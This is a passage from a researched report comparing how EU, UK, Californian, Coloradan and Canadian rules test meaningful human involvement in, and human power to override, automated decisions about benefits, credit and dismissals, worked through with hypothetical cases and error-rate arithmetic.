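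The clarification would matter most to organisations that could employ reviewers but would rather not. At present, a customer can argue that a bank's automated refusal was not necessary because an employee could have assessed the application. Under the May wording, that argument would no longer be enough on its own. The bank would still have to offer human intervention afterwards, but more people would get a reviewer only if they asked for one. As at the welfare agency, most wrong decisions could go unreviewed.

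A related amendment on access requests could affect how many people find out that they have grounds to ask. EDRi objected that the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests that were not exclusively about data protection. A driver who wants their data to contest a deactivation might make such a request. The Council's May draft was narrower and treated a request as excessive if the organisation could demonstrate an abusive intention. In June the presidency asked governments about an alternative under which "reasonable grounds to believe" in such an intention would be enough.

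Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has its own position, White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing netzpolitik.org, expects that in February 2027. On that timetable, the package will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders had requested for agreement on all pending simplification packages. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, a bank relying on the contract exception must still show that automation is necessary under the existing wording.

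## How do the United Kingdom, California and Colorado test human involvement?

The United Kingdom, California and Colorado have recently adopted tests of human involvement, but for different purposes. In the UK, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. California will require a person to check any dismissal that relies mainly on software. Colorado's rules treat a score as having influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it, unless the organisation shows otherwise.

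A hypothetical dismissal shows how the three tests differ. A private company with 2,000 call-centre employees uses software that scores them on calls handled per hour. The software gives one woman 31 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her. She had spent three weeks training new colleagues, which the software counted as idle time. A manager approves the recommendation, and she loses her job.

### The United Kingdom's new articles

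The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of this UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have reportedly been in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, confirms on its page *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that all the act's data protection provisions now apply.

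Under Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The involvement must be in taking the decision, so offering an appeal afterwards does not satisfy the test. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The article doesn't say how much weight profiling should have. The natural reading is that the more a decision depends on a score like the call-centre worker's, the more the manager must contribute for the involvement to be meaningful.

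UK law became more permissive about full automation. The old article, like the EU's, allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the new articles, an organisation can usually rely on another lawful basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, if it provides safeguards. It may not rely on the new basis of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes Parliament has approved in advance, such as preventing crime.

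Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can fully automate a significant decision that uses such data in only two cases. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. In the second, there is a substantial public interest, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

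Article 22C retains four safeguards for solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The call-centre worker would have these rights only if the manager's approval did not count as meaningful involvement. She could then use them to explain the three weeks of training.

This arrangement still gives companies an incentive to add just enough human review to escape the safeguards. The incentive is weaker than before, because a company that admits to full automation no longer needs to qualify for one of the three old exceptions. Some organisations may therefore be more honest about what their software decides. Others may stop reviewing cases before a decision is made, so that only people who complain get a human review.

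### What counts as meaningful in Britain

The law firm Kennedys notes in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* that the act does not define "meaningful". Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to require a minimum review, or to accept a signature as sufficient. They can also add to the four safeguards, but cannot use these regulations to amend Article 22C.

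Under the ICO's current guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no person was meaningfully involved. The ICO interprets "decision" broadly. The current test is stricter on employers than the ICO's older guidance, which described a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement. Read literally, the older wording would have excluded the call-centre dismissal from the rules once the manager clicked "approve".

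The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

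The committee's standard is demanding. The call-centre manager saw the score of 31 before anything else, and even a careful manager might then read the rest of the file as confirming it. Checking for this would require evidence of how the manager reached the decision, not only which documents were available. The committee can only advise the government, so its standard is not binding, and neither are its recommendations for an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body.

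### The duty to inquire

Public law offers another way to challenge a decision that a person has signed. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (reported in 1977), the House of Lords reviewed a minister's order that a council carry out a plan to reorganise its schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Courts now apply this "Tameside duty" to decisions by public bodies generally.

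An agency's usual defence, that an official made the decision, can be used to argue that the duty to inquire applies to automated decision systems. Suppose the welfare agency says that an official decided to refuse the woman with the back wages, so the data protection safeguards do not apply. Her lawyer could reply that the official therefore had a duty to inquire. If the official saw only the score of 0.35 and never looked at the payroll record, the agency would have to defend that as a reasonable way of finding out her income. The argument works whether or not the official's involvement was meaningful under Article 22A.

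Judges normally let a public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A claimant must also go to court quickly and find out what the official read. An agency could argue that relying on software that is 98% accurate is a reasonable way to inquire, though that defence would be weaker if the agency already knew that the software misread back wages.

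The Tameside duty would not help the call-centre worker, because her employer is a private company. She might have a claim for unfair dismissal, where it could matter whether the company investigated adequately, but that claim doesn't depend on whether software was involved.

### California's law on dismissals

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (2026), the bill's author, it is the first such law in the United States.

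The California Legislature weakened this check before passing it. An earlier version required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, examples of work, peer reviews or witness interviews, according to a legislative analysis. The version lawmakers passed lets the reviewer use the data behind the output or other relevant supporting information, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers.

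That change could decide the call-centre case. A reviewer who opens the call log will find that the woman handled very few calls, which matches the software's score because the software calculated the score from that log. Only her supervisor's rota shows that she was training colleagues. An independent investigation would probably have included the rota or a conversation with the supervisor, but a check against the system's own data could miss both.

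The reviewer can stop the dismissal. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A reviewer who knew about the training would therefore have to reject the score. The weakness is that the reviewer doesn't have to look for much.

Afterwards, the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. She can then ask for a description of the data about her. This would be the call-centre worker's first chance to learn that the software had counted training as idle time, but she would already have lost her job. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its notification requirements.

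The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) record other concessions. Earlier versions would have let workers sue and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final law gives them only a description of that data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so if the company wrongly dismissed 40 people and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $20,000 in penalties. Enforcers can also seek other relief.

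The duty to corroborate applies only when an employer relies primarily on the software, so employers can also avoid it by giving the software a smaller role. An employer might say that the score was one consideration among several and that the manager's general impression mattered more. To enforce the duty, the state would need evidence of how the manager had actually weighed these considerations.

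### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency has written a more exact definition of human involvement, in rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply when software substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision on that basis.

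A manager who sees only the score of 31 fails the second part, even with full authority to reject the recommendation. The company would then have to give notice before using the system and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions apply, including for some tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do a job. If the manager's review satisfies all three parts, these rules don't cover the software, and employees get neither the opt-out nor the appeal. The definition has no time requirement, so a company could argue that a knowledgeable manager analysed everything relevant in two minutes.

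The same review can pass one Californian test and fail the other. Checking the score against the call log may be enough to corroborate it under SB 947, but the privacy rules also require the reviewer to consider other relevant information, and the supervisor's rota is surely relevant. The company could therefore have checked the dismissal as SB 947 requires and still owe the woman an appeal under the privacy rules.

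The privacy rules cover fewer employers than SB 947. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. SB 947 has no minimum number of employees and also covers public employers.

### Colorado's presumption

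The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, including one about employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. To meet that test, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. A dismissal appears to qualify as an important decision, because the law protects employees and counts a decision that "terminates" access to an opportunity as an adverse outcome.

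Anyone outside the company would find it difficult to prove that an output affected the outcome. Even the manager may not know whether the score of 31 decided it. The state's attorney general addressed this problem in Rule 6.2, adopted in November 2026. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on recruitment that quotes the adopted text, the rule presumes influence if software produces an output such as a score or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision.

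To rebut the presumption, the organisation can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. Evidence that the decision-maker had the necessary time, authority and expertise, or departed from the output, supports its case. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their scores. The presumption of influence still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who simply hires the highest-ranked candidate cannot rebut it.

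In August, the attorney general had considered two drafts, both published in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, an organisation could show that the decision-maker never saw the output, or recorded an independent judgment before seeing it. Under the second, the test was whether the decision-maker had reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and understanding to act on it. The adopted evidence is closer to the second draft but also includes time. Employers can produce it more easily because managers can look at the score first, but it is weaker evidence of independence, since a manager who has already seen a score of 31 may look for reasons to agree with it.

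Business groups objected to the presumption. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that a correlation between an output and a decision does not establish causation. That is correct, and agreement alone is poor evidence of influence. If the software and a manager who never sees its scores each judge nine cases in ten correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

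The presumption is still reasonable, because the organisation can rebut it and, as in disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR, holds most of the evidence about how its reviewers work. Failing to rebut it means only that the law's duties apply to the dismissal, not that the dismissal was unlawful or discriminatory. The presumption mainly disadvantages careful employers that keep few records, since they could fail to rebut it despite a genuine review.

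Once the law applies, the company has 30 days after the dismissal to explain in plain language what the software contributed to the decision. The woman can ask the company to correct inaccurate data, which could include the record that classed her training as idle time. She could not challenge the score itself, because the law does not require companies to correct scores or predictions. She can also ask for a human review. According to Staney, the company must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without help from AI.

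Colorado's standard for that review is stricter than the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the software's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm would struggle to use that exception if it had dismissed one employee, but might have a better case if it had rejected 50,000 job applicants.

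### Who has to prove what

| Law | Who must show what about the manager's role | What the dismissed woman can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No presumption, though the company must be able to explain its process to the ICO | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest, if the decision was solely automated |
| California, SB 947 | The state must show that the company relied solely on the score, or relied on it primarily without corroboration | A notice and a description of her data |
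| California's privacy rules | No presumption, but the manager's review must meet all three parts of the definition to count | An opt-out or a human appeal, if human involvement was missing |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 and Rule 6.2 | The company must rebut the presumption that the score influenced the manager | An explanation, correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |

Suppose the manager approved the dismissal after looking only at the score, and the company has no record that he or she considered anything else. In Colorado, the lack of evidence counts against the company. In Britain, the woman has a strong case if the facts come out, but she or the ICO must first question the company's claim that a manager decided. Under California's SB 947, the state would first have to show that the company relied solely or primarily on the score. The company would have broken the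 law, but the violation might go undiscovered unless the woman complains or an official investigates.

Now suppose the manager spent half an hour on the case, read the personnel file and the rota, and still decided to dismiss her. The British safeguards and California's privacy rules would probably not apply. The company would satisfy SB 947 if the manager found the score accurate and complete, but that finding would be hard to reconcile with the rota. In Colorado, the company could probably rebut the presumption with notes of the review. The woman would then have no right to a second review there, even if the manager's judgment was poor.

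Colorado gives employees the greatest advantage on proof, but they cannot yet rely on it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement and asked for at least 12 months to comply in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

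Self-employed drivers and couriers who lose access to an app would gain little from either state's employment provisions. California's legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" in SB 947 and removed references to deactivating accounts. Colorado's law covers work that creates or may create an employer–employee relationship, and excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. If Uber's software closed a driver's account on suspicion of fraud, the driver could fall outside Colorado's law for both reasons.

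## How far must a person be able to override the system?

Legal requirements differ by system. The EU AI Act will require that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to reverse its outputs and stop it. The EU's rules on platform work also protect staff from punishment for overriding a system, and Canada's federal rules require more human involvement as the possible harm increases. The British and American tests mostly concern how much a person contributed to a decision, so they do little to establish how much of the system that person can undo.

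### Six powers

"Override" covers at least six powers, from ignoring one output to getting rid of the system.

| Power | Example at the welfare agency | What it needs to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | A caseworker ignores the score of 0.35 and decides from the payslip | Access to the whole file and time to read it |
| Change an output | The caseworker replaces "refuse" with "pay" before the letter goes out | Authority to enter a different result, and software that accepts it |
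| Reverse a decision after it took effect | An official restores support a month later and pays the arrears | A record of the decision, and harm that the agency can still repair |
| Suspend the system for a group of cases | A supervisor halts automatic refusals for everyone with back wages | A way to identify the group, and staff to take over its claims |
| Stop the system | A manager halts all the software's decisions | Another way to handle every claim |
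| Withdraw it for good | The board ends the contract | A contract that allows this, and staff who still know how to assess claims |

An agency can have some of these powers without the others. A manager may be able to stop the software entirely but not correct a single claim, because only the supplier can edit records. Disregarding an output achieves nothing if the software sends refusals automatically, so the caseworker must also be able to change the result.

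The powers lower in the table affect more people and are usually more disruptive to use. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 monthly claims involve back wages, and the software wrongly refuses 300 of them. Suspending the software for that group would give each of the agency's 100 caseworkers ten extra files a month. Stopping it altogether would leave them to assess all 100,000 claims. If each claim takes half an hour without software, that is 50,000 hours of work a month, and caseworkers working 160 hours each have only 16,000. About two-thirds of claimants would have to wait, so a manager whose only option was to stop the software altogether might reasonably leave it running despite knowing about the fault.

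All six powers also depend on what happens to people who use them. A supervisor who suspends the software and is then held responsible for the backlog may hesitate to do so again, even if the suspension was right.

### What Article 14 requires of providers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many that assess people for benefits, credit, jobs and dismissal. Its duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, not on the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026, says the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The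 provider can build measures into the software, such as a screen that shows the payslip beside the score. It can also specify measures for the deployer, such as a limit on the number of files each reviewer handles per day.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Points (a) to (c) concern knowledge. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. At the welfare agency, they would need to know that the software handles irregular income badly and what a score of 0.35 means. If the scores are accurate, 35 of every 100 claimants with that score qualify for support, which is a good reason to read the file before refusing support.

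Point (d) covers the first three powers in the table. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. But reversing an output may not undo its effects. For example, changing "refuse" to "pay" in the record doesn't cancel an eviction caused by the refusal.

Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For a robot arm, a safe state may mean that the arm stops moving. The safe state is less obvious for benefits software that also pays people, because halting everything would stop the payments too. A safer halt would continue existing payments and hold back new refusals, and the provider would have to plan for this. Article 14 doesn't mention suspending a system for one group of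 cases, but "intervene" is broad enough to include it. The deployer's management still decides whether to withdraw the system permanently.

Paragraph 4 requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each output. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording suggests that a person must take part in the decision. They argue that a well-prepared overseer with a working switch may protect people better than an official who approves everything. That is plausible, but an overseer who can reverse any of the agency's 30,000 monthly refusals may still read only a few of them.

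Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that this ability is hard to verify. An inspector can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but that is poor evidence that the person could overturn an output, and the ability decays when the system works well. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The objection is only partly right, since an inspector could enter an override on a test claim and see whether the refusal letter still goes out. It is much harder to test whether a tired reviewer with a full queue would enter an override.

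Some existing tools would probably fail even the simple test. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to audit eight products that let people without specialist training build predictive models. Most did not let users meaningfully override decisions about fairness or adjust the fairness settings. These were tools for building models rather than finished hiring systems, so the result is only weak evidence of what employers will be able to buy.

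Paragraph 5 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 makes human approval a condition of acting. It is essential that the two people check separately. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2), but if the second simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. But EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

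### What the Act requires about automation bias

Point (b) appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. On a narrow reading, a warning in the manual would be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to read it that way, but they reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that providers must take measures that make the bias less likely.

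The text itself sets no limit on how often reviewers may wrongly follow the system, and it doesn't require anyone to test them. It also leaves out the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. A cautious provider might fill the screen with warnings that the score may be wrong, which could encourage reviewers to overturn correct decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if that means some human error.

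The duty to address automation bias falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and trains the staff. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty because they must give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. This reading is reasonable, but a court could reject it because the rules for deployers do not mention automation bias.

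Proving a violation would be hard. A caseworker who missed the back wages might have missed them without any software, so a single wrongful refusal is weak evidence of one. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps that might show a reviewer approving files seconds apart.

It is also hard to show that a reviewer wrongly followed a system when people disagree about the right answer. In one example, a hiring tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum the provider set as its measure of fairness. The reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law would not bind them to the provider's figure.

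Following the AI Act would not ensure that a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency could teach its caseworkers about automation bias, and they might still follow the score so closely that the decision counts as solely automated.

### What deployers owe, and from when

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use a high-risk system as the provider instructs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a claimant challenges a refusal after eight months, the log might already have been deleted, unless another law required the agency to keep it.

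Article 26 also turns one of the six powers into a duty. If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Once the welfare agency knew about 300 wrongful refusals a month, correcting the claims of people who complained might not have been enough. The article refers to suspending the system but doesn't specify whether suspending it for back wages alone would satisfy the duty.

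Sometimes the provider cannot easily supply the information the deployer needs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model. The firm that builds the software must ensure that it meets the high-risk requirements, but may not know enough about the underlying model to do so. The employer gets its information from that firm, so it may struggle to oversee the system.

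Other systems fall outside these duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring is unlikely to count as AI under the Act. A provider can also declare that a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people. Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

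None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the December 2027 date replaces 2 August 2026, though some press reports in August 2026 still gave the old date.

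The rules will cover systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The welfare agency could therefore keep its present software until then without meeting Article 14. A bank that installed loan software in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to meet Article 14.

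### Account closures under the Platform Work Directive

Unlike the AI Act's oversight rules, the European Union's Platform Work Directive protects the people who override automated decisions. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee these decisions effectively, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these people for doing their job. If a reviewer rejected 50 of the software's proposed suspensions in a week, a manager could check whether the rejections were correct but could not punish the reviewer for making them.

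The rule that a person must decide on suspensions and closures has no exception for urgent cases. If software detects at three in the morning that a stranger may be using a courier's account, the platform needs somebody on duty to suspend it. The staffing cost is significant, particularly for small companies. But the directive does not define how much attention the decision requires, so a platform might try to meet the rule with a night clerk who approves every suspension the software recommends.

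Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and provide a contact person the worker can discuss it with. The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of having made the decision, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible.

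The two deadlines start at different times. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but if the suspension violated her rights, it should have corrected it by 15 March. A platform that waits for complaints before checking its decisions could therefore miss the correction deadline. Article 11 does not apply to workers who also count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, so some self-employed people must rely on that regulation instead.

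Most couriers cannot use these rights yet, because only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had met it, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, while about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report, points to Lithuania as the fourth. In Germany, the chamber representing the federal states had recently called on the government to produce a draft bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

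The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". An EU directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so a courier in Germany cannot sue a platform for breaking Article 10 until Germany passes a law, although the GDPR already applies.

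### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, ties the amount of human involvement to the possible harm. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels. Effects at Level I are brief and reversible. At Level II they are likely to be reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV irreversible and perpetual.

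The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At both of these levels, the department must have a backup in case the system becomes unavailable, which also makes the system easier to stop. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

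This approach puts reviewers where mistakes would do the most damage, but much depends on how a department classifies its own system. A department could place software that refuses income support at Level II because it can pay the arrears later and so considers a refusal reversible, even though the woman with the back wages might consider the loss of her home irreversible.

A questionnaire score above 50% puts a system at Level III, which requires a person to make the final decision. But the questionnaire reduces the score by 15% if the department reports enough safeguards, so a system that scored 58% could drop to Level II, which has no such requirement. Good safeguards do reduce risk, but a final decision by a person is the safeguard that matters most to a refused claimant.

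| Power | EU AI Act | Platform Work Directive | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard or change an output | The provider must make this possible | Overseers must have the authority | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| Reverse a decision | The provider must enable overseers to reverse an output | The platform must correct a violation of rights or offer compensation | The department must explain how to challenge it |
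| Suspend for a group of cases | Not mentioned separately | Possible by modifying the system | Not mentioned separately |
| Stop the system | The provider must supply a stop procedure, and the deployer must suspend a risky system | The platform must discontinue use where appropriate | The department needs a backup at Levels III and IV |
| Withdraw it for good | Left to the deployer | The platform must discontinue use where appropriate | Left to the department |

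### Should reviewers be free to override?

Giving reviewers wide discretion can make outcomes less equal. Suppose an agency's software refuses 30% of claims in each of two towns. Reviewers overturn 10% of the refusals in one town and 2% in the other, for reasons unconnected with the claims. The final refusal rates are 27% and 29.4%, and the reviewers have caused the whole difference. If these were two ethnic groups instead of two towns, the agency would have introduced discrimination through its safeguard, and nobody could detect it by reading a single file.

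Reviewers can also use overrides to replace a rule they dislike. A caseworker who thinks the income limit is too low might grant claims that the agency must by law refuse. Legislators set that limit, and claimants whose files went to other caseworkers would still be refused. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that people who override a system too often can violate the rights of those it assesses, whether or not the overrides make decisions more accurate on average.

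A reviewer may stop overriding the system if doing so is too much trouble. If approval takes one click and an override requires a 20-minute report, a caseworker with three minutes per file could review about six other files in the time each report takes. Needing a supervisor's consent can have the same effect, especially if the system's refusal goes out before the supervisor replies. Verfassungsblog (2025) warned that the human involvement required by EU technology law may give the appearance of oversight without the substance.

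Limits on overrides are easier to justify for disagreements about policy than for factual corrections. The agency could let caseworkers correct an income figure on their own, with the payslip as evidence, but require a panel to approve any departure from the income rule. It could ask for a one-line reason for each override and for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing with the software is not always easier than overriding it. Auditors could compare override rates across reviewers and groups of claimants, and would soon notice the two towns.

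The agency could also set different limits depending on who a mistake would harm. It might let a caseworker acting alone change a refusal to a payment, but require a colleague's agreement for the reverse. This would protect people entitled to support, but would also lead to some additional wrongful grants.

### Decisions too fast or too final to reverse

Some decisions happen too quickly for anyone to intervene. When a customer pays by card, the bank's fraud software may approve or block the payment in less than a second. People can control such decisions only by setting limits beforehand (anticipatory control). The bank could bar the software from blocking small payments at pharmacies, let customers confirm a suspicious payment by phone, and have staff review a sample of blocked payments the next day. Baum and Laux expect advance limits to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast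 and in too many places for people to correct them as they go.

Other decisions leave plenty of time beforehand, but their effects cannot be undone. A court can annul a wrongful deportation, but by then the deportee may have been in danger for months. Reversing the decision later does little to help, so a person needs to examine it before it takes effect. This supports Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision where the effects would be hard to reverse.

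A refusal of benefits can formally be reversed, but its effects become harder to undo each week the claimant goes without money. The agency can later pay the woman with the back wages what it owes her, but it can't return her flat if the landlord has let it to someone else. She needs the money now, so delaying the refusal letter would not help her. A provisional payment during the review would help, but the agency might never recover the money from claimants who turn out not to qualify. If 1,500 people a month asked for a review, the agency would have to pay all of them while they waited.

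## Do people catch a system's mistakes when asked to?

In experiments, people catch some of a system's mistakes, miss many others and overturn some correct outputs, so the power to override doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its wrong outputs reviewers catch, and what share of its correct outputs they overturn.

### When overriding reduces errors

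The imaginary welfare agency's software gets 2,000 of 100,000 monthly claims wrong. Suppose caseworkers review every claim and catch half of these errors, which leaves 1,000. If they also overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, they create 980 new errors. The total is then 1,980, only 20 fewer than without review. If they overturn 2% of the correct outputs, the total is 2,960, which is 960 more than without review.

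Overriding lowers the total number of errors only if:

catch rate × system error rate > wrongful override rate × share of correct outputs

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. At the agency, this means caseworkers must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one (98,000 ÷ 2,000). Better software raises the required ratio. If caseworkers catch half the errors and overturn 0.9% of correct outputs, they reduce today's 2,000 errors to 1,882. If the supplier cut the software's errors to 500, caseworkers overriding at the same rates would increase the total to about 1,145.

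The rule assumes only two possible outcomes, pay or refuse, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it. If caseworkers also set the amount of a benefit, they might replace one wrong figure with another, and review would have to be even better to correct as many errors as it introduces.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this trade-off with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from their response bias (how readily they override). In the standard version of the model, a reviewer who overrides only glaring cases might catch 16% of errors and overturn 0.13% of correct outputs. If the same reviewer were more suspicious, with no change in sensitivity, they could catch 50% of errors but would overturn 2.3% of correct outputs. At the agency, overriding only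 glaring cases would reduce the total to about 1,815 errors, while the more suspicious approach would increase it to about 3,230. An instruction to "be more critical" changes only the response bias, so it could increase the total number of errors.

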